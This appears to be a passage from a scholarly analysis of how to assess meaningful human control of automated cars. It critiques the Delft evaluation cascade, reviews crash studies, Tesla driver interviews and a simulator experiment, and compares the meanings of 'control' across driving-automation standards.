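An engineer choosing between two designs, or an official deciding whether to approve one, needs a procedure for applying the definitions of tracking and tracing to a particular car and the people around it. The procedure should identify bad arrangements. Researchers at Delft have tried scoring tables, crash reviews, interviews and a driving simulator.

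### The evaluation cascade

For the tracing condition, Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a scoring table called the *evaluation cascade*. An assessor considers everyone who might matter, such as the driver and the engineers, and scores each of them on four aspects:

- A: operational control of the vehicle;
- B: human involvement;
- C: the ability to understand and use the system;
- D: the ability to understand one's own moral responsibility for it.

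The scale has six points, presumably 0 to 5, since the published results are out of 5. For each aspect from A to D, the assessor finds the highest score that anyone achieves. The final score is the lowest of these.

If Aᵢ is person *i*'s score for operational control, and Bᵢ, Cᵢ and Dᵢ are that person's other scores, the whole procedure comes down to

$$T = \min\left(\max_i A_i,\ \max_i B_i,\ \max_i C_i,\ \max_i D_i\right)$$

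The order of the aspects does not affect T, but it lets the assessor see where the score first drops. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that a dual-mode vehicle, which either a person or the automation can drive, scored 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 for each kind of understanding. Its final score was therefore 2 out of 5. An assessor who considered only who was operating the vehicle would have missed the low scores for understanding.

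Keeping the lowest score is better than averaging. The average for the dual-mode vehicle would be 3.25, because the two easy aspects would make up for the two difficult ones. But comparing scores across aspects assumes that a 4 for involvement is worth as much as a 4 for understanding, and it is hard to see how an assessor could check that.

Driverless cars also need special treatment, because the rule counts only the scores of human agents. A robotaxi that nobody is driving would get 0 for operational control, and since the rule takes the minimum, its final score would also be 0. Yet the theory allows people to have meaningful control of a vehicle that none of them operates. Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain the first aspect by saying that there can be no control unless something operates the vehicle, which suggests that the software's score should count towards that aspect too.

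### Half the understanding each

The cascade has a more serious fault. The tracing condition requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues themselves point out. But the rule takes the highest score for each aspect separately, so the two scores can come from different people.

Suppose an assessor rates the driver of a Level 2 car and the engineer who designed its lane centring. The driver can override the car at any time and accepts full responsibility for it, but has little idea when the lane centring will fail. The engineer knows exactly when it will fail but thinks crashes are the driver's problem.

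| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest score | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B: human involvement | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C: understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D: understanding of responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5, although neither person comes close to meeting the tracing condition. Knowledge and responsibility are split between them, as they are between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who accept responsibility for using it.

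The remedy is to combine the two kinds of understanding within each person before looking for the best person:

$$T' = \min\left(\max_i A_i,\ \max_i B_i,\ \max_i \min(C_i, D_i)\right)$$

The driver's and the engineer's lower scores are both 1, so the car now gets 1 out of 5. The revised score also rises when it should. If the engineer comes to accept some responsibility and rises from 1 to 4 on the last aspect, the revised score rises from 1 to 4, while the original score stays at 4.

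Even under the revised rule, a well-informed engineer could make up for a driver who cannot do the job. To ensure that every task on which safety depends has a suitable person, an assessor would have to apply the rule to each task separately. For watching the road, for example, only the driver's scores would count.

### Three crashes

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) describes much the same split between driver and engineer in three real crashes. Two are those at Williston and Tempe. In the third, in May 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, and its driver suffered minor injuries. The official report on that crash was still pending, so the review relies on police statements to the press.

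Calvert and colleagues conclude that the automation had operational control in all three cases. It was steering and managing the speed, and the person at the wheel was doing nothing that affected the car's movement. They add that this kind of analysis shows no gap in control even when the car gives control back, because either the car or the driver has control, whether or not the driver is ready.

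They then apply the two conditions. Tracking failed because the cars should have braked or swerved for what was in front of them and did neither in time. For tracing, they first consider the drivers, who can be expected to know that others may blame them for a crash. But Calvert and colleagues cite research suggesting that people cannot monitor automation as well as the job demands, and doubt that these drivers properly understood what the car, or they themselves, could do. The companies had published the limits of their systems, so they did understand them. However, many had used disclaimers to protect themselves from blame, which the review takes as a sign that the designers did not fully recognise their own responsibility.

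So the designers had the first kind of understanding and the drivers had the second, but nobody had both. Calvert and colleagues conclude that none of the three systems was under meaningful human control, and the revised rule gives the same result. If an assessor entered the same judgements in the original cascade, it would not show this gap, because the designers would supply a high score for C and the drivers a high score for D.

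The conclusion about the designers is the weakest part of the argument, because they only have to be *in a position* to understand their responsibility, regardless of what a company's disclaimer says. For the drivers, the conclusion relies on research about people in general, since the review could not establish what two of the three drivers were doing.

Calvert and colleagues extend their conclusion to vehicles at Levels 1 to 3. The three crashes they review cannot support this extension, because a car that crashes will nearly always seem to have failed to track somebody's reasons, and the review includes no uneventful trips for comparison. Research on monitoring supports it better, but mainly for Level 2, where the person's job is mostly to supervise.

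The review mentions two remedies that other researchers have proposed. One is never to relieve drivers of the operational tasks, and the other is to skip the levels of automation that require an immediate response from the driver. Calvert and colleagues also want the authorities that approve vehicles to consider meaningful human control, and suggest that responsibility might also trace to these authorities.

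### Components and a cyclist

A designer can see from a low score that something is wrong, but not which part to change. In *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) therefore break the system into core components, most of which belong to the vehicle or the driver. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say the taxonomy also covers infrastructure and the environment. At Williston, for example, an assessor could separately examine how the car detected crossing vehicles, how it measured the driver's attention, what the driver knew about Autopilot, and whether the road was suitable for it.

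Calvert and Mecacci also use the taxonomy as the starting point for a mathematical model, in which they connect the components and write equations for some of the connections. They tried the model on a highly automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist on an urban road. The human reasons in the model are traffic safety and arriving on time.

These two reasons can conflict. Suppose the car can pass immediately with 0.8 m to spare, or wait 15 seconds and leave 1.5 m. An equation can rank these options only after somebody has decided how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. A designer can then use the model to work out what follows from that decision, but not to show that the decision was right.

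Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that much of the model rests on assumptions. There is too little evidence for general equations about moral responsibility or how drivers learn. They consider it infeasible for now to describe mathematically how society's values affect the risks it accepts. The Delft group's later framework for putting meaningful human control into practice leaves industry and researchers to work out the detailed conditions for each application.

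Measuring the driver's reasons is difficult too. The Delft project planned a large simulator study of personality and take-overs, but the pandemic reduced it to two studies in which the lead researchers tested themselves. Its preliminary results suggested that drivers do not always do what they intend. A driver may intend to give cyclists plenty of room and then squeeze past one when late for work. A designer who wants the car to track this driver's reasons has to decide whether it should follow what the driver intends or what the driver usually does.

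### What Tesla drivers reported

Crash reviews and models leave out what people experience on ordinary trips. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined that experience through 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system that could also make turns and follow a route on city streets. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average, and the analysis covered 99 of them, leaving out four that were in German. These are the same interviews in which drivers described nudging the wheel to satisfy the software, so the two sets of findings are not independent.

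To assess tracking, the researchers used a program to search the transcripts for passages about four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane-keeping. The program looked for related words close together, such as "emergency" and "braking". The researchers then asked whether the feature in each passage behaved as Tesla says it should, and whether the driver felt safe or trusted it. They treated the first as the manufacturer's expectation and the second as the driver's.

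For blind-spot monitoring and lane-keeping, the answer to both questions was yes in more than 80% of the passages. One user with no peripheral vision on the right side said the display made it harder to merge into another car by accident. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Several drivers said these features had prevented a crash, but others described the car braking for no reason or failing to react to debris. Sometimes a feature worried the driver even though it worked as designed, as when the car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles.

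No passage described a feature failing while the driver still felt safe. The method could hardly have found such a case, because it relied on the same driver's account to judge both whether the feature failed and whether the driver felt safe. Drivers who wrongly trust a feature usually don't know that it is failing, so they have nothing to report. They may also be in the most danger. On the Swedish test track, every driver who crashed reported high trust in the car.

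To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues considered only the driver, because Tesla's guidelines make the driver responsible. They looked for evidence that drivers knew they had to stay alert and hold the wheel, were ready to take over, and accepted responsibility. Of the 99 people, 39 described driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one. Nineteen explicitly agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility. The other 80 may not have rejected responsibility, since the figures only count people who mentioned a point.

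Drivers' care depended heavily on which system they were using. They were generally more careful with Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which they trusted less, and relaxed with Autopilot on the motorway. Asked about keeping their hands on the wheel, one replied, "Autopilot no, FSD beta yes". Twenty-six people said their alertness varied with the system, and 28 said their readiness to take over did. These findings agree with the month-long trial on public roads in which drivers became more disengaged as they got used to Volvo's lane centring.

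Some drivers claimed instead that automation made them more attentive, because they no longer had to make small steering corrections and could look further ahead or check the mirrors. They may well have looked around more, but the Swedish test-track results suggest that drivers can watch the road and still not be ready to act.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that Tesla's systems do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control. This is reasonable for the drivers, who mostly knew the rules and accepted responsibility but did not consistently do what the job required. It is less secure for tracing, because the researchers did not interview any of Tesla's engineers. Also, if the company's instructions determine whom to assess, the company can use them to keep its own staff out of the assessment.

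The sample is a further limitation because the researchers recruited people through online Tesla groups and by referral. Tesla had also chosen Full Self-Driving Beta users partly by their safety scores, so these users may have been more careful than other owners. The interviews contain only what drivers said, so readers cannot tell from them when a driver's account was wrong.

### A motorcyclist in the simulator

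*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports an experiment that compared what drivers said with what they did. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were mostly students and researchers at Delft. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, they repeatedly drove 1.4 km along a two-lane rural road, overtaking slower vehicles while others came towards them. They had a steering wheel, but their speed was fixed at 50 km/h.

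Each participant completed one manual drive and eight automated drives, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control. In the traded mode, the automation stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel with more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and gradually resumed after the driver had stopped turning it for a second. At some point in every automated drive, the car steered into a motorcyclist's path without warning and would hit them unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might make mistakes and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

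After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible. The researchers had made 15 predictions about how these ratings would relate to the driving data.

Only one of the 15 predictions came true. The more the driver and the motor pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Participants also mentioned strong resistance in the wheel as a reason for feeling misunderstood. But the car followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver, so the rating measured how well the path and the steering forces happened to suit the driver. A designer could raise it by tuning the motor without making the car any more responsive to people's reasons.

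Behaviour and ratings diverged most clearly on sufficient control. The researchers had predicted that people who reacted faster to the failure would feel more in control, but the slower ones felt more in control. One possible explanation is that people who feel in control become complacent and react late. The researchers doubt this because haptic control had both the faster reactions and the higher ratings. However, their calculation adjusted for the difference between the two modes, so complacency could still explain the pattern within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control.

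The result may also be due to chance. With 15 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce 0.75 significant results on average. The link between opposing forces and feeling misunderstood (p = 0.001) remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, but the link between slow reactions and felt control (p = 0.014) does not.

People's reports and behaviour mostly agreed when the two modes were compared. With haptic steering, people felt more in control and more as if they were working together with the car, although the researchers treat these differences as exploratory. They also reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a longer time to collision.

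Some of this advantage may come from how the researchers measured it. They counted a reaction as beginning when the driver took authority from the automation in the traded mode, but when the driver and the motor first pushed against each other in the haptic mode. They also reported more takeovers with haptic steering, where they counted each new episode of this pushing as a takeover. They measured peak force and time to collision the same way in both modes, and these results also favour haptic steering, but the difference in time to collision was only about a third of a standard deviation.

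The responsibility ratings were high in both modes and did not differ significantly. Telling people they had to supervise seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even though the system made supervising difficult. If so, a carmaker could raise its drivers' score on the last aspect of the cascade by showing a notice on the screen. Under the original rule, the company's engineers would supply the technical understanding, and the car would pass without anybody being better able to prevent a crash.

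### Opinions about control

Asking drivers is the right way to assess some parts of meaningful human control. For example, a driver's own answer is good evidence of whether they understand that others may blame them, because it concerns what they believe. It is not good evidence of whether they can intervene in time. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with the moving dot, help from the computer reduced people's influence but made them feel more in control. Because such ratings can rise when control falls, they do not measure control, however carefully researchers collect them.

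Each requirement needs a test that could prove the people involved wrong.

| Requirement | What a rating can show | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| The car responds to the relevant reasons | Whether the driver likes its behaviour | Change the reasons or the road, and see whether the car behaves differently |
| Someone understands the system | How confident that person is | Ask the person to predict what the car will do in set situations |
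| The driver can intervene | How much control the driver feels | Stage a failure without warning |
| Someone understands their responsibility | What that person believes | Ask before anything goes wrong, and ask the designers too |

The cascade relies on opinions in a different way, because an assessor chooses its scores. Under the revised rule, the example car's final score rises from 1 to 3 if a second assessor thinks slightly better of the driver and gives 3 for understanding the system. Such disagreements are likely. When two researchers independently checked the participants' comments in the simulator study for factors that affected their experience, they agreed on 38 of 57 before discussing the rest. Assessors could base the scores on tests like those in the table instead of on their impressions.

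Behaviour is not sufficient evidence by itself either. A driver with a hand on the wheel may be ready to steer or may only be preventing the software's warnings. In a proposition accompanying the doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (June 2026), Suryana holds that many critical judgements about people rely on behaviour alone and overlook the reasons behind it. Comparing the two kinds of evidence, as the simulator study did, is therefore sound, even though most of the study's predictions failed.

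The simulator study suggests that manufacturers could include such results in their safety evidence for type approval. It also suggests testing drivers and remote operators the same way, provided the automation in the test supports meaningful control. Otherwise, the test would measure how well people cope with a badly designed system. With one confirmed prediction out of 15, it is too early to approve a car on the basis of these ratings. The ratings are already useful for choosing between two steering designs, as long as the designer also checks what happens to the motorcyclist.

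An approval authority would also need a pass mark. Another of Suryana's propositions is that nobody will ever hear a system described as *fully* under meaningful human control. If that is right, the authority has to decide how much control is enough. ISO 26262 at least attaches percentages of drivers to its controllability classes, though the usual test for them is weak. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say their theory does not cover how much control a person must have to be a suitable target for moral responsibility. Without a pass mark, an official cannot use a score of 2 out of 5 to decide whether to allow the car on the road, although engineers can use it to see what to improve.

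## What a shared vocabulary of control needs

A pass mark for control would be of little use if the officials and engineers applying it meant different things by the word. This can happen even with careful definitions, because several disciplines have given the same words exact but different meanings. These seven words are especially likely to cause misunderstanding.

| Word | One meaning | Another meaning |
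|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Keeping a quantity, such as lane position, close to a set value (engineering) | Responding to the relevant people's reasons (Delft group) |
| Tracing | Following blame back to the same person's earlier choice (moral philosophy) | Finding someone in the design or use of a system who understands both the system and their own responsibility (Delft group) |
| Controllability | Some sequence of inputs can bring a machine from any state to any other (control theory) | People are likely to avert harm when a hazard arises (vehicle safety) |
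| System | Hardware and software, without the driver (driving automation standards) | The car and its driver, and sometimes the traffic rules and institutions too (psychology, Delft group) |
| Driver | Whoever performs part or all of the driving task (engineering) | Whoever the law treats as the driver, even while a machine does all the driving (German law) |
| Autonomy | Operating without human help (engineering) | Governing oneself by one's own reasons (moral philosophy) |
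| Responsibility | A task that someone assigns in advance (engineering) | Being a fair target for blame (philosophy), or having to pay (law) |

Sometimes people seem to disagree only because they use the same word in different senses. An engineer could truthfully say that Autosteer was tracking well until the Williston crash, and a philosopher could truthfully reply that the car had failed to track its driver's reasons.

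"Responsibility" is more dangerous, because a change of meaning can make a bad argument look valid. Suppose a carmaker argues that the driver was responsible for watching the road and didn't, so he is responsible for the crash. The first "responsible" means that he was assigned a task, and the second means that he is to blame. The conclusion needs at least one more premise, that the driver was able to do the task, and the experiments on supervision put that in doubt.

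A term can have different meanings even within one organisation. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), controllability can mean the driver's likelihood of coping safely in normal use, at the system's limits or after a failure. ISO 26262 also counts what other road users can do, but it considers only malfunctions. The truck at Williston therefore raises a question of controllability only under the 2020 definition.

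### What the existing glossaries leave out

SAE International wanted J3016 to be useful in engineering, law, the media and public discussion, but not to cover everything. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a contributor to the current edition says the aim is to keep J3016 at a "Constitution" level, so that other taskforces can write more specific definitions consistent with it. J3016 therefore describes the roles that designers intend for people and machines, but doesn't address whether people can fill those roles.

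Two documents on human factors supply some of what is missing. SAE International's *Human Factors Definitions for Automated Driving and Related Research Topics* (J3114, 2016) gives working definitions for Levels 2 to 4. It focuses on the interface between the vehicle and its user, so it does little to describe the control that a software engineer or a road authority has.

ISO's 2020 report describes transitions in more detail and gives separate names to periods that researchers had confused. In the earlier example, the car reached its limit 7.0 seconds after requesting help, which ISO calls the *total time budget*, and the driver first clearly steered after 2.9 seconds, which ISO calls the *take-over time*. The report also separates the physical side of releasing control, which ends when the driver's hands and feet leave the controls, from the mental side, in which the driver makes sure that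 the automation has taken over. It acknowledges that the end of the mental side is harder to observe.

But some of ISO's terms overlap. "Manual control" includes whatever part of the driving a person still does while lower-level automation is on. "Automated driving" includes any phase in which a system at Levels 1 to 5 does part of the task. A driver who steers while adaptive cruise control manages the speed is therefore in manual control and automated driving at once. ISO's report also concentrates on what drivers do and what state they are in, and doesn't cover what the law allows or requires them to do.

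BSI, the British national standards body, published the vocabulary *Connected and automated mobility* (2023) for users including insurers, regulators and legislators. The vocabulary limits "automated driving" to cases in which an automated driving system performs the whole driving task. The last minutes of the Williston trip were therefore automated driving by ISO's definition but not by BSI's.

BSI and SAE also disagree about remote driving. SAE's definition includes an owner who stands beside a car and holds down a button while it parks itself. BSI's excludes that owner because it covers only people who rely on cameras or other aids to see the road. BSI also uses "handover" for a transfer in either direction and treats "takeover" as a synonym, which removes the distinction Maggi and colleagues drew between giving up driving and taking it on. In the British legislation, a "transition demand"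 is the car's request for a person to take over, whereas in BSI's vocabulary it is the procedure that follows the request.

The 2023 edition has no entries for control, controllability, driver, authority or responsibility, although its definitions use several of these words. BSI has since replaced it with a sixth edition, *Connected and automated mobility (CAM) vocabulary*, which defines 131 terms and reflects the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

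The Delft group starts from responsibility instead. In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) offer a framework for organisations that can change how automated vehicles work. They describe meaningful human control as a "control philosophy" rather than a theory of how to operate a vehicle. Because its conditions don't depend on any particular person performing a particular task, the framework can cover engineers and control-centre staff, but an assessor still has to find out who must act and how quickly. Calvert and colleagues cite research by Eriksson and Stanton in which take-over times ranged from 2 to 26 seconds, so the answer could make a large difference to a design.

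They also define operational control as the *ability* to interact with the controls that move the vehicle. By that definition, the driver at Williston had operational control until the impact. The Delft group's earlier review of three crashes had concluded that the automation had operational control because it was steering. Both conclusions are correct, since the review was about what the automation was doing, not what the driver could do.

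### Describing the control system first

A rule that J3016 adopted from Bryant Walker Smith, and that he restates in *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), would prevent many of these confusions. The rule is that anyone who says "control" should first describe the control system they mean. They should state the system's goals, inputs, processes and outputs to the extent that a human designer has determined them. Where no designer has, they should state what authority the people or computers in the system have.

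Applied to Autosteer, the rule gives a short description:

- *Goal:* keep the car in its lane.
- *Input:* the car's position relative to the lane markings.
- *Process:* calculate a steering correction from the error.
- *Output:* the angle of the front wheels.
- *Authority:* the driver decides when to switch Autosteer on and may overrule it at any time.

The crossing truck isn't in this description, so "Autosteer was in control" can be true of the car's position in its lane without implying anything about avoiding a collision.

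Someone else might mean the larger system of driver and car. Its goal is to arrive safely, and its inputs include what the driver sees. No designer determined how he would judge the traffic, so the description should include his authority to brake, steer or leave the driving to Autopilot. This larger system was not in control, because it had stopped receiving an input it needed. The two descriptions don't conflict, because they concern different control systems.

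The rule also works for software that learns to drive from examples. Engineers choose its goals and training data but don't write out how it turns a camera image into a steering angle. For such software, the speaker should state what it is free to do, such as rejecting a path that a remote assistant suggests.

Smith adds two useful distinctions. The first is between *checking* something, which means limiting what it does, and *commandeering* it, which means directing it. A robotaxi checks an assistant when it rejects the assistant's path, while an assistant who chooses the path commandeers the car. The second distinction is between the ability to control something and the exercise of that control.

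A description that follows the rule is clear, but it does not show whether the arrangement is reasonable. It may correctly state that the driver has authority to overrule the steering, even if a fault would take the car out of its lane in half a second. It may also omit whether the driver has a duty to watch for the fault, or what evidence there is that people can do so.

### What a full statement contains

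The list below adds the missing items. It combines accounts from engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, but none of these groups has agreed on it as a standard, and someone else might divide the items differently. Each item is included because omitting it causes a particular confusion.

| Item | Account that supplies it | Confusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | SAE's roles for the user and the automation; the Delft group for people further away | "The system was in control" may or may not include the driver |
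| Over what, and towards what goal | Feedback control; the tracking condition for whose goals matter | Good lane-keeping passes for good driving |
| At which level | Michon's three levels | Choosing a destination passes for driving |
| By what means | Shared and traded control; remote driving and remote assistance | Advice passes for steering |
| In which conditions | The operational design domain | People apply a claim about motorways to a road with junctions |
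| In what time | Time-to-line-crossing; the total time budget | An override seems useful however late the driver learns of the danger |
| With what ability, and whether the person used it | Controllability ratings; research on monitoring | A driver who could have braked passes for one who was ready to brake |
| With what authority | Flemisch and colleagues; Smith's rule | The power to refuse a manoeuvre passes for the power to choose one |
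| With what duty | Traffic law | A driver who stops paying attention seems to have no duty left |
| With what knowledge | The tracing condition | A person seems to control equipment that they don't understand |
| On what evidence | Experiments and crash investigations | Feeling in control passes for having control |

Knowledge needs its own line because a person can have working controls and permission to use them without knowing what they are dealing with. Calvert and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Sensors connected to a new automatic control system were faulty, and the pilots did not know the system was installed. A statement that covered only who could operate the aircraft's controls would leave out the pilots' lack of knowledge.

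Duty is hard to specify for a different reason. Calvert and colleagues note that maritime regulations rely on terms such as "Good Seamanship", which are not well defined for people who program automated ships. The Vienna Convention's requirement that drivers take proper care causes a similar problem on land. Experienced drivers know roughly what that means, but a programmer needs to know, for example, how far the car should stay from a cyclist.

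A full statement about a remote assistant might read as follows. *The assistant had tactical control of the robotaxi's path around the lorry. The car was standing on a street inside its operational design domain, so she could take as long as she needed. She could choose any path that the software would accept, and she chose one on her screen. Her employer had authorised her to do this and required her to follow local traffic rules, which she knew. The company's log records the path she chose and when she chose it.*

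Nobody would ordinarily talk like this, and they rarely need to. If the car drives around the lorry without incident, "the assistant chose the path" is enough. The other items become useful when someone questions one of them, for example after the car crosses a solid line.

### The driver at Williston, sense by sense

The sentence "The driver was in control" is a good test for the list because people can agree on the facts of the Williston crash and still disagree about whether the sentence is true. The table replaces it with a more specific claim for each sense of control.

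| Sense | What the claim then means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | His steering and braking were correcting the car's path and speed | False for the last 111 seconds |
| Controllability in control theory | Steering could bring the car to any position and heading | True of the car, whoever was in it |
| Strategic control | He decided where the car was going | True |
| Tactical control | He decided how the car would respond to the truck | False, and nobody else decided either |
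| Shared or traded control | He was steering, alone or together with Autosteer | False |
| Controllability in vehicle safety | Someone in his seat could probably have averted the harm | Probably true of an attentive driver, doubtful for an inattentive one |
| Authority | He was free to overrule Autopilot | True |
| Supervisory control | He was watching the automation and would intervene if necessary | False, as far as the evidence shows |
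| Being in the loop | He was driving by hand and following the traffic | False |
| Sense of agency | He felt that his own actions were moving the car | Unknown |
| Legal control | He was the driver and had a duty to control the car | True, but he did not fulfil the duty |
| Guidance control | His failure to brake came from his own reasons-responsive mechanism, and braking would have changed the outcome | Undetermined, because nobody knows why he wasn't paying attention |
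| Meaningful human control | The car responded to the relevant reasons, and a suitable person understood the car and their own responsibility | False, because the car did not respond to his plan to arrive safely |

The claims about his power, permission and duty are true, but the claims about what he was doing in the last two minutes are false. A fair replacement for the original sentence is *he could have controlled the car and had a duty to, but he was not doing so, and nothing else was responding to the truck*. This doesn't suggest that he was driving attentively or that he was helpless.

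Tesla's log and the NTSB's report settle most of the claims once each has a definite meaning. More evidence could have settled the question of guidance control, but the answer on meaningful human control also depends on how one reads the theory's two conditions.

### Whether to drop the word, fix it or mark it

SAE's policy of avoiding the word "control" works well inside J3016, where engineers only have to record who does which part of the driving. It has had less effect elsewhere. ISO's 2020 report draws on J3016 but still describes drivers as releasing and regaining control. The word also appears in the Vienna Convention and in national statutes, which no standards body can amend.

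A popular word can gain official use even when experts discourage it, as "self-driving" did. SAE advises against it, but BSI included it in its vocabulary because it is the term the public understands best. It then entered British law in the title "authorised self-driving entity". In IMI's *Don't get caught at the wheel, get your automated driving terminology right*, a contributor to BSI's vocabulary describes how the industry moved from "autonomous" to "automated" and now increasingly talks about "self-driving".

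Smith warns that defining a term does not remove its other meanings, which is a difficulty for lawmakers who might prefer to give control one fixed meaning. The amendment to the Vienna Convention gave "dynamic control" something like a fixed meaning, but it relied largely on the adjective to do so, and "control" in Article 8 kept its older, vaguer meaning. The campaigners who introduced "meaningful human control" were concerned with control over individual attacks, but others soon used the phrase for control over weapon systems in general.

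Any single meaning would also exclude something important. If control meant the power to override the machine, the design that let the driver at Williston stop paying attention would seem unrelated to control. If it meant following the road, a driver who had been looking at her phone could offer as an excuse that she had not been in control. Smith also worries that emphasizing human authority makes it harder to defend technology that restricts people. Speed limiters and alcohol locks would reduce a driver's control in that sense, though he argues that they could substantially improve road safety.

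Lawmakers can also leave "control" undefined. According to Smith, the US Congress did this deliberately in securities law in 1934, because it doubted that it could anticipate all the ways of exercising control over a company. Courts have therefore had to decide what it means case by case. This makes the law harder to evade, but it would work badly for driving, because drivers and carmakers would often find out what control required of them only after a crash.

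The best policy is to keep several meanings of "control" and specify which one is meant. A treaty or manual can use terms such as "dynamic control" or "tactical control" without changing older uses of the word. Ordinary verbs are often enough. A crash report can state separately whether the driver *could* control the car, *was* controlling it, *was free to* control it and *had to* control it. Separating these four questions would have prevented much of the confusion about Williston.

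The weakness of this policy is that people drop the marks. A headline writer will shorten "the driver was free to overrule the automation" to "the driver was in control", just as people shortened the phrase about individual attacks. Standards bodies can do little about headlines, but they can recommend marked terms for approval documents, contracts and crash reports, where a misreading does more harm than a few extra words. Owners need simpler language, and "This car may not brake for a truck crossing the road" warns them better than any statement about who is in control.

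Marking which meaning of "control" is intended would make it easier to recognize disputes about who ought to have control or who deserves blame, though it would not settle them. Researchers could test whether marking helps by giving engineers, lawyers and psychologists the same account of a crash, with the word "control" alone in half the copies and marked terms in the rest. They would then ask what the driver could have done and was obliged to do. If the marked terms did not bring the answers closer together, they would not be worth adopting. The coming revision of J3016 would be a good occasion to run this test.
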